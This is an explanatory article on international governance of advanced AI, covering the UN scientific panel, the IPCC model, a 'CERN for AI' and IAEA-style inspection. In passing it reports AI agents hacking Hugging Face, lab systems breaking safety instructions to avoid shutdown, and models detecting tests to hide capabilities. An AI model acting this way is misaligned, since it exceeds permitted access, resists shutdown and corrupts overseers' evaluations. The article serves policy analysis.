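# International governance of advanced AI: scientific panels, nuclear-style agencies and the calls for them

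## What international oversight of AI would have to do

International governance of advanced AI covers the institutions and agreements through which states would jointly oversee the most capable general-purpose AI systems. "Advanced AI", or "frontier AI", means the leading systems at a given time and those that companies are about to build. Some proposals would only set up a committee of experts to report on the evidence. Others would send inspectors into data centres or ban some kinds of development by treaty. Little of this exists yet. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI, but no international body can inspect an AI developer or order one to stop. In April 2026, proposals for international control of computing power were still at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage", according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

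### Why national law might not be enough

One argument for international oversight is that the harms of AI cross borders. A company can build a system in one country, a customer in a second can rent it over the internet, and the damage can fall on a third. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of AI that helps someone reinvent a dangerous chemical or write malicious software. The paper, written by a group that included academics and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also argues that national regulation may fail even at home, because a state that supervises its own developers strictly remains exposed to systems from countries that do not.

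The other argument concerns competition. Suppose two companies would both prefer that everyone spent six more months on safety testing. If only one does so, it falls six months behind its rival and gains little safety, since the rival's system arrives anyway. So neither waits, though both would have liked an agreement to do so. The same reasoning applies to states, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) documents how far it has taken hold in the United States. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the need to "accelerate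 American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Rendall and colleagues think such a race could end badly in three ways: the other side wins, the race starts a war, or humans lose control of the systems they were racing to build. On loss of control, they cite AI systems that already knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them, including the OpenAI agents that hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026.

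The competition argument is weaker than its slogans suggest, though. The same paper says China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" (AI far beyond human ability in nearly all intellectual work), and it calls for the United States to improve safety both on its own and by agreement. If that is right about China, a country that slowed down alone would lose less than talk of a race implies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) finds that scholars mostly avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon.

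The two arguments also imply different memberships. Competition at the frontier involves a few countries, above all the United States and China, and an agreement among them might settle it. Dangerous systems that anyone can use from anywhere require rules that apply in nearly every country. Ho and colleagues suggest that small groups of leading states may have to deal with urgent risks first, but warn that such a group may find it harder to recruit other countries later.

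### Compute, treaties and verification

Most of the stricter proposals rely on the fact that companies train advanced AI models by running enormous numbers of calculations on thousands of specialised chips in data centres. This processing power is called "compute", and people measure it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Ansari gives three reasons why regulators prefer to control compute rather than data or algorithms: large training runs can be detected because they need buildings and a great deal of electricity, governments can deny people the chips, and the calculations can be counted. The supply chain is also narrow. Brundage's 2025 essay *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* notes that the world has only one TSMC (the Taiwanese company that manufactures the most advanced chips) and one ASML (the Dutch company that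 makes the machines for printing them).

The European Union's AI Act already uses such a measure. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Ansari reports that the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months, so the threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. Meanwhile, when Ho and colleagues wrote, the cost of the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which don't change the number of operations, but part comes from better algorithms, which need fewer operations for the same result. Capabilities that once required training above the threshold can therefore appear in models below it.

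A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it under international law, whereas states can drop a declaration of principles without breaking any obligation. Verification means checking whether the parties do what they agreed to. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) calls it "a central piece of the AI governance puzzle". Verification hardly exists for AI, even inside national borders. Ansari finds that regulators in the European Union, the United States and Britain have relied on companies' self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

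### Five functions

An international body for AI could do any of five jobs, and phrases such as "an IAEA for AI" (after the International Atomic Energy Agency) tend to refer to several at once.

An international body could assess what current AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how sure the experts are, and leave the response to governments. It could also set standards, for instance on which tests a developer must run before releasing a model. Ho and colleagues pair this with helping national regulators put the standards into practice.

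Compliance can be verified more or less intrusively, and more intrusive checks are harder to agree on. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, states report on themselves. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, goes further and examines whether each country has adopted adequate rules and, in some cases, whether it applies them. The most intrusive system would have inspectors visit large data centres, somewhat as IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites.

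Enforcing rules means penalizing violators, which a verification body usually cannot do. The IAEA, for example, inspects and assesses the evidence, then reports to its member states and the UN Security Council, which decide how to respond (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). In aviation, states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification, so those jurisdictions lose market access without an international police force having to act. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could likewise refuse to import AI from uncertified countries.

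The remaining job is to share research or access to AI itself. Sharing can be an aim in its own right, to benefit countries that cannot afford to develop such systems, or a way to persuade countries to accept the other four jobs.

Which of these jobs an international body needs to do depends on the problem it is meant to solve. Ho and colleagues matched functions to goals. To make development and use safe, they thought standards and help with applying them were necessary, and monitoring only a "maybe". To manage geopolitical rivalry, they thought monitoring and control of inputs such as chips were necessary, and left out standards. A fairly mild institution can therefore satisfy someone who mainly fears accidents and misuse, but not someone who mainly fears a race between states.

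Four existing bodies are often cited as models, and Microsoft's *Global Governance* has a chapter on each. Besides the IAEA and ICAO, they are the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, and CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory.

| Body | Assesses evidence | Sets standards | Verifies compliance | Enforces rules | Shares benefits or research | Powers |
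|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Yes | No | No | No | No | Publishes reports whose key texts governments approve line by line; cannot oblige anyone to act |
| IAEA | In part, on technical questions | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Inspects nuclear sites and refers breaches to the Security Council |
| ICAO | No | Yes | Yes | No, but states may bar flights | In part, through help to regulators | Sets aviation standards and checks whether countries have adopted them |
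| CERN | No | No | No | No | Yes | Runs a common laboratory; has no authority over research elsewhere |

None of the four enforces its own rules. Punishing violators of AI rules would require either an agency with more power than the nuclear precedent provides or action by member states.

### Two ways of sorting the proposals

Researchers have produced two main classifications of the proposed institutions. Ho and colleagues started with the functions these institutions would perform. They listed eight narrowly defined functions, separating, for example, building frontier systems from researching their safety. They then grouped the functions into four idealised institutions and raised a serious doubt about each.

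A Commission on Frontier AI would do for AI roughly what the IPCC does for climate, if it avoided political capture and had enough research to assess. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance, though setting standards is slow and AI develops quickly. A Frontier AI Collaborative, modelled on the vaccine alliance Gavi, would buy or build AI for countries that the market serves badly, but it could spread dangerous capabilities along with useful ones. An AI Safety Project would bring together researchers, chips and access to models for large-scale safety research, but it might draw safety experts away from the companies where they are most needed. The paper does not claim that this grouping is the best one.

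*International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review from the Institute for Law & AI by Maas and Villalobos, sorts 49 proposals for new bodies under seven models.

| Model | Institutions often cited as examples | Counterpart among the four |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | IPCC | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | G7, G20, UN climate conferences | None |
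| Coordination of policy and regulation | ICAO, World Trade Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA, arms-control treaties | Advanced AI Governance Organization, as monitor |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | None |
| International joint research | CERN, Human Genome Project | AI Safety Project |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Frontier AI Collaborative |

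The longer list adds forums where governments negotiate a response, and bodies that warn of emergencies and coordinate what follows. It also splits Ho and colleagues' governance organization into two, which seems more useful than the additions. A government might well let outsiders audit its regulator in return for access to foreign markets but still refuse to let inspectors into its data centres. Putting both functions in one category hides where that government would stop cooperating.

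Maas and Villalobos caution that new institutions are only one route. States can also regulate at home and let the effects spread through trade, apply existing international law, or give existing organisations new duties. In recent years they have tended to extend the institutions they have instead of founding new ones. Neither classification tries to establish which model would work. The review leaves that question to further research, and its count of proposals shows only which models people have suggested. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, finds that nuclear models appear dominant among AI governance proposals, particularly those about global catastrophe.

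### A "CERN for AI"

A "CERN for AI" would be a joint laboratory, rather than a panel or an inspectorate, in which several countries pool money, chips and researchers. Twelve European countries founded the original CERN by binding treaty after the Second World War because none of them could match the United States or the Soviet Union in physics on its own, according to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*.

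Advocates of a "CERN for AI" want different kinds of laboratory. Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence proposed an open one, where collaborators would freely share data and knowledge. Ian Hogarth, who later chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, imagined an "island", a highly secure site for joint research on superintelligence. Miotti's version would be the world's only advanced AI facility, with a moratorium on work elsewhere above a set level of compute. In Europe the phrase often means catching up in AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, invoked CERN when she called for pooled resources to make Europe "a global leader in AI innovation". The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* quotes those words in support of its own plan.

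The best-known supporter is Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who has called such a laboratory the best path for the last few years before AGI. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would favour a pause if every other big AI company agreed to one. He replied, "I think so," and described his old hope that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI drew near (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). By July he was also promoting something closer to a regulator, a US-led standards body that would vet models before release and be modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026).

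This laboratory would do research itself, whereas a panel reads other people's research and an inspectorate checks other people's conduct. It would place no limits on anyone else. Wasil points out that if the purpose is to end a race, states must also forbid the same research everywhere else and be able to catch violators, which raises the problem of verification again. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) accordingly pairs the laboratory, which would train the frontier models, with an agency that would supervise how it shares them. Such a project would also concentrate power. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that it would take perhaps unprecedented coordination between states and, if it succeeded, could become powerful relative to any single member.

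### Five positions and three questions

Five positions dominate the debate. Some people want a scientific panel and, at least for now, nothing stronger. Others want an agency modelled on the IAEA; Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes one that would harmonise and monitor national rules based on compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want a treaty that halts dangerous advances and leaves today's safe applications alone. A fourth group, including Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, would start with a bilateral regime between the United States and China and let other countries follow. Critics such as Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, oppose all plans for a global agency because they think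 AI is too unlike nuclear technology for the same design to work. Company employees and researchers have argued for versions of several of these positions in open letters.

Writers on international oversight disagree on three questions. The first is whether anyone could verify compliance, given that software is easy to copy and hide even if data centres are not. The second is whether the states that matter would join, and whether they would still comply when it went against their interests. The third is whether scientists must agree on the danger before governments bind themselves. Wasil notes that the IAEA was created after the atomic bomb had shown how dangerous it was, while experts on advanced AI still dispute whether and when the worst harms would arrive. Ho and colleagues argue that some of the risks may call for international action before they materialise.

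## A scientific panel that assesses the evidence

Of the five positions, supporting a scientific panel commits governments to the least. The panel only reports on the evidence, so a state that backs one reveals no secrets, accepts no limits on its companies and loses little if a rival acts in bad faith. Governments can therefore create a panel while they still disagree about how to respond to its findings.

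Panels are also cheap. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the UN's AI panel, provides for staff support "within existing resources" and for donations. Germany, Japan, Spain and one private fund have so far contributed money or help in kind.

People from rival countries can serve on the same panel, as they do on the UN's, which has 40 members from 37 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran. Its co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters at a United Nations briefing in July 2026 that national differences had not been the hardest part, because scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusions. Ressa has an interest in saying so, and the members speak for themselves, not their governments. Still, the panel agreed on a text in under four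 months, which 40 officials from those countries would probably not have done.

Countries without their own experts have the most to gain from a scientific panel. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reports that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and even in advanced economies most governments lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. Without a panel, these governments have to rely on what AI companies tell them or what a more powerful government chooses to share.

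### How the IPCC writes a report

The usual model is the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. Each of its reports starts with scoping, in which experts nominated by governments and observer organisations draft an outline. Member governments then amend and approve the outline in a plenary session, so they decide which questions the scientists will answer.

Governments also help to choose the scientists. They and observer organisations put forward names, and a bureau of elected scientists picks the authors, looking for a balance of expertise and regions. The authors are unpaid. They assess what others have published, without doing new research for the report, and use fixed terms to state how confident they are in each main finding. "Likely", for instance, means a probability of at least 66%.

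Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. Separate review editors check that the authors have dealt with every comment. Government delegates then meet the authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line. Every delegation has to accept each sentence, but the authors can refuse wording that their chapters don't support. Governments accept the long chapters as a whole, without editing them line by line.

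A government that has approved a sentence about warming under this procedure can't easily dispute it at the next climate negotiation. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, describes the arrangement as a balance in which governments have enough say to find the reports legitimate, while experts keep control of the evidence. Oweke formerly negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Most of them wanted governments to have a similar role in the AI panel.

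Line-by-line approval by governments is slow and makes the IPCC somewhat less independent. An IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, consider line-by-line approval the most serious problem for the IPCC's independence, worse than its funding. A delegation from an oil-exporting country, for example, can hold out for weaker wording.

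Six years between reports would be too long for AI. According to one study that the UN panel cites, the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If that continued, the systems would be able to complete tasks more than a thousand times longer by the time the next report came out.

### The UN panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI began as a recommendation from the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. That group spent nearly a year mapping gaps in the international discussion and decided that governments needed a common factual basis (Minkara, 2026). The UN General Assembly committed to creating a panel in September 2024 and established it on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote.

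The resolution required the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend 40 members for the Assembly to appoint, with no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation and no UN employees. Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest. Secretary-General António Guterres picked the 40 from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies reviewed the applicants, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Their three-year terms began on 12 February 2026. The members elected two chairs: Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

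The appointments went to a vote because the United States asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, whose links to Russian state institutions it saw as a possible conflict of interest. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

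The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the UN was going well beyond its mandate and expertise, the Associated Press reported. Lovelace said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that it was also unhappy with the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel's members.

The complaint about authority does not fit the panel very well. *Putting humans at the centre* (Lennon and Mohamed, 2026), written for the UN's own news service, explains that the panel cannot set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, so there is no authority to cede. The complaint about transparency is stronger. Britain's representative, who did not share the American objection to the panel's existence, urged its members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish those procedures.

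Oweke reports that governments could not agree on detailed rules and adopted a vague resolution instead, so the panel had to invent its own procedures. Developing countries wanted governments to have a way to guide the panel's administration, while richer countries fiercely opposed any opening for political influence. As a result, no government approves the panel's text. This spares the panel the IPCC's slowest step, but it also allows a government that dislikes a finding to say it never agreed to it.

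The mandate has other limits. The panel synthesises existing research, so it cannot commission experiments. It must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, along with any thematic briefs it thinks necessary. It may cover only civilian matters, which the members took to exclude autonomous weapons and the military aspects of the misuse of chemical and biological technology. Governments worried about an AI race between armed rivals will therefore find little about its military side in the panel's work.

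### What the panel found

The panel first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. According to Ressa, the members wrote the report in about a month and a half. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

Its central finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. These figures run only to May. Tests are also becoming less useful, because models score almost perfectly on a growing number of them, may have memorised the answers to others, and can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which would allow them to hide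 what they can do.

The panel's members agreed that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". An AI agent is a system that plans and acts by itself towards a goal. In the laboratory, AI systems have already broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel concluded that the gap between AI capabilities and the methods for managing their risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

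The panel also reported that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15% and the rest of the world has 10%. It attributed 91% of the notable AI models of 2025 to private firms. An agreement among a few countries and firms could therefore cover most frontier AI development, but it would leave out most of the countries affected.

Much of the report deals with harms and benefits that have already occurred. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. Chatbots that flatter users and confirm whatever they believe have played a part in severe mental health crises, some fatal. AI has also helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and saved thousands of at-risk patients from preventable blindness. The screening worked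 there because a care network already existed to treat the people it identified.

The panel's account of what is still unknown may be the most useful part of its report for negotiators. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect, and the panel declined to draw a general conclusion about jobs. It found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that researchers poorly understand the size of the danger. It counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found little evidence on whether they work.

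The members did not always keep their promise to avoid advice. They wrote that AI agents are "a step change that demands action", and described a UN platform for talks between developers, states and scientists as "one promising option". But they took no position on whether an international body should examine models before release, the question that divides the camps in this debate. Governments therefore can't cite the panel for or against such a body. At the launch, an Al Jazeera journalist asked why the panel had not recommended one. The question was topical because the US government had just lifted an 18-day suspension of two Anthropic models. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute our ability to provide" scientific evidence.

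### What the Geneva dialogue did with the report

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting to discuss the panel's findings. It opened in Geneva on 6 July, five days after the panel's report came out, so delegations had little time to study it. The programme set aside one hour for the panel's presentation, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). More than 3,000 people attended the two-day meeting, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

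The meeting produced a summary by its two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who saw four areas of "emerging convergence". According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, delegates broadly agreed that AI holds promise if countries build the capacity to use it, that gaps in computing power and skills persist, that human rights and above all children need protection, and that no government or company can govern AI alone. These areas clearly reflect the panel's findings on access and on children, but they don't include its warning about losing control of AI agents, although safe and trustworthy AI had its own session.

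*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions in preparation for the meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. This suggests that a panel can't make delegations agree on what matters most just by giving them the same facts.

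Tanner and colleagues also privately discussed the summer's meetings with participants they do not name. Several thought the report had moved the UN's conversation beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Others found the Geneva debate abstract, with no clear path forward. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027, where the chairs must seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities. The Assembly has not yet authorised any session after that, although the panel's term runs to February 2029.

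### The International AI Safety Report

An older body already did similar work for a smaller group of countries. At Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments agreed to support a joint review of the science on advanced AI, chaired by Bengio. Britain's technology ministry, DSIT (2024), published the first version in May 2024 and describes the aim as a "shared, science-based, up-to-date understanding" of the safety of these systems. A full edition followed in January 2025 and a second in February 2026.

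Independent experts write the International AI Safety Report, with more than 100 contributing to the 2026 edition. An advisory panel with nominees from about 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN comments on drafts, but the writers decide what to include. The report covers general-purpose AI and its risks, a narrower subject than the UN panel's. The writers group these risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market.

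The 2026 edition concluded that capabilities were still improving because of new training techniques and because models were being allowed to compute for longer before answering. It found that tests before release had become less reliable, partly because more models can distinguish a test from real use. Several companies had released models with extra safeguards after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. It also described the "evidence dilemma", a concept the UN panel later adopted, in which policymakers risk relying on weak evidence if they act early and acting too late if they wait.

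Because AI can change a lot in a year, the writers issued two short "key updates" between editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second, a month later, covered technical safeguards. Participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion said that California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw on the report and that the report's risk categories appear in Chinese AI law.

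| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | A bureau of elected scientists, from nominations by governments and observer organisations | The General Assembly, from a list by the Secretary-General | Britain chose the chair, who leads the writers; governments nominate advisers |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The panel's members, by broad consensus | The chair and writers, after advisers comment |
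| How often it reports | Full assessment every six to seven years, with special reports between | Every year, with thematic briefs between | About every year, with key updates between |
| May it recommend policy? | No | No | No |

### Objections to panels

Both AI bodies have cut the IPCC's timetable from years to months, which answers much, but not all, of the criticism that panels are slow. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will have grown three- to eightfold by the time the next annual report appears. Speed also reduces quality. Oweke points out that the long climate cycles leave room for extensive review, and that the UN panel's thematic briefs, its quickest products, get less scrutiny than its annual report. Before the Assembly settled the panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel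 on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise in which working groups would publish reports twice a year, plus extra ones on urgent topics, first as preliminary drafts and then in final form after wider consultation. The panel could still adopt something similar, since the resolution leaves its working methods open.

Consensus may also dilute the findings. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", since the most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation to get in. Consensus is still useful, because when 40 people from 37 countries agree that nobody can guarantee control of advanced AI, a minister can't dismiss the claim as one faction's alarmism. But a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster also needs to know how bad the more worried experts think things could get, and how many of them there are. The panel's mandate is to document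 disagreement as well as consensus, but Tucker and colleagues found that it had mostly smoothed the disagreement over. They ask it to set out the competing views and grade its confidence in each finding, much as the IPCC does. That remedy seems right, and the panel would need no new powers to adopt it.

Bengio chairs both the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel. The two cover many of the same risks, and the UN panel repeatedly cites the other report as evidence, so agreement between them does not amount to two independent confirmations. The case for keeping both rests on their different audiences. The International AI Safety Report can go deeper into the most advanced systems. The UN panel answers to all 193 member states and covers matters that the other mostly leaves aside, such as the poor performance of AI in most of the world's 7,000 languages. It would make sense for the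 UN panel to rely openly on the other report for technical questions and spend its own time on the rest.

Dependence on company data is harder to fix. The UN panel warns that developers design most safety tests of their own systems and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel bases its claims about capabilities on the same kind of evidence without explaining how it corrects for this. They are partly right, since the panel's account of how well Anthropic's Mythos model finds software flaws relies heavily on Anthropic's own publications. But the panel also cites Mozilla, which fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026 with the help of such models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The doubling time for software tasks, which Tucker and colleagues call "developer-adjacent", comes from METR,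 a nonprofit that tests AI models but does not build them.

Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, Oweke notes. Candidates had to declare their interests to the UN, but Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations for individual members and no figures for what each donor gave. They see no evidence of capture and do not doubt the members' integrity. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the UN could do the same at little cost.

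But publishing declarations would not get the panel more data. If a company declines to share its internal test results, the panel can record the gap in its next report, but it has no power to demand the results or to enter a laboratory and rerun the tests.

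## An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency

Inspectors with a right of entry could check what a scientific panel has to take on trust. The usual model is the IAEA, which has inspected nuclear sites since the 1960s. OpenAI's leaders suggested an equivalent for superintelligence in 2023, and Belfield lists the Pope and UN Secretary-General António Guterres among the other early supporters. None of them offered a detailed design, which Belfield thinks left the idea open to easy criticism. The IAEA began as a modest replacement for a plan that had failed, and it took decades to acquire its present powers.

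### From the Baruch Plan to the Additional Protocol

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. With a licence, countries could still do harmless work such as using isotopes in medicine.

Baruch took the idea of ownership from a report by a committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The committee doubted that inspection alone could work. If rival states ran their own enrichment plants, inspectors would always be looking for small thefts from large, legal programmes. If only the authority could run such plants, the existence of a national one would prove a violation.

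Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. Under his plan, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and would not surrender its veto. At the end of 1946, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

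Hatz reviews two accounts of the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. They conclude that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will also look unfair to its rivals. The accounts are compatible, but the second has a clearer implication for AI, because a leading country will be tempted to propose rules that preserve its lead.

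President Eisenhower proposed something less ambitious in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, an agency that would spread civilian nuclear technology. The IAEA opened in 1957. Its statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. States kept their own reactors and enrichment plants. At first the agency's checks covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

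The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, gave the agency much more to do. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA checks on all their nuclear material, while the five states that had already tested a bomb promised to pursue disarmament. Under Article III, members may export nuclear material and the equipment for processing it to states without nuclear weapons only if the IAEA can check how the buyer uses them, so a country that refuses inspection also loses its suppliers. Belfield notes that the agency agreed its standard terms for these inspections in the early 1970s, about thirteen years after its founding.

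The NPT succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, the superpowers could by then destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The researchers doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers share some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they visited regularly. They had missed it because they checked only the material Iraq declared. In 1997 the agency adopted a model Additional Protocol to address this weakness. States that accept it must report on uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment, even where no nuclear material is present. They must also let inspectors into undeclared places, usually at 24 hours'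 notice. The protocol is voluntary, and more than 140 states have brought it into force.

### How safeguards work

The IAEA calls its system of declarations, accounting and inspections "safeguards." A state first declares its nuclear material to the agency, along with the design of each facility that handles it. Inspectors then compare the design with the actual building, since an extra pipe could later carry material out unseen.

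The agency then audits the material much as an accountant audits money. The operator of a plant records everything that enters and leaves, and at regular intervals measures what is there. The sum is simple:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg, ships 50 kg and finds 108 kg at the end, 2 kg are missing. Someone may have taken them, but they may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off. In a big plant, measurement error can hide much larger losses. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kg.

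To decide how much missing material matters, the agency uses a "significant quantity", roughly the smallest amount that might be enough for a bomb. The figure is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. The measurement error in the large plant would therefore equal ten significant quantities. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready for use in a weapon, the agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about a month.

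Because these calculations leave such gaps, inspectors also visit nuclear facilities. They weigh and sample the material, check the seals on containers and review footage from cameras they have installed. They also wipe surfaces with cloths to collect microscopic particles, which can reveal undeclared enrichment. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), by the legal scholar Jianyun Huang, presents the Additional Protocol as a way to increase this scrutiny as the risk grows.

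If the inspectors find a breach by a state, the agency's Director General reports it to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board decides whether the state has failed to comply. It can demand that the state remedy the breach, cut off the agency's technical help, and report the case to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

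North Korea went through the whole sequence. In 1992 it declared a small amount of separated plutonium, but the agency's samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused to let inspectors into two places where they suspected it kept the waste. In April 1993 the Board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council, which urged it to comply but imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of the country's first nuclear test. The agency's accounting worked and its inspectors were right, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons. The Board later reported Iran and Syria to the Security Council as well.

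AI has no measure as durable as the IAEA's "significant quantity", which for plutonium is eight kilograms. That amount is as dangerous today as it was in 1970, but a threshold counted in arithmetic operations goes out of date. An AI agency would need to keep revising its threshold, and its members would argue over each revision.

### Access in return for inspection

States accept nuclear inspectors because they get benefits in return. The NPT guarantees its members the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the IAEA helps them use it for electricity, medicine and farming. Advocates of an AI agency want to offer a similar bargain, usually with advanced chips or access to AI models as the reward.

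The bargain is hard to copy for AI. A power reactor can supply a city with electricity without giving the government a bomb, provided that someone keeps track of the fuel. With a general-purpose AI model, however, the same file may provide both the benefits and the danger. A model that helps a hospital design drugs might also help a terrorist design a toxin, so an agency would often have to share access to a model under restrictions instead of handing it over.

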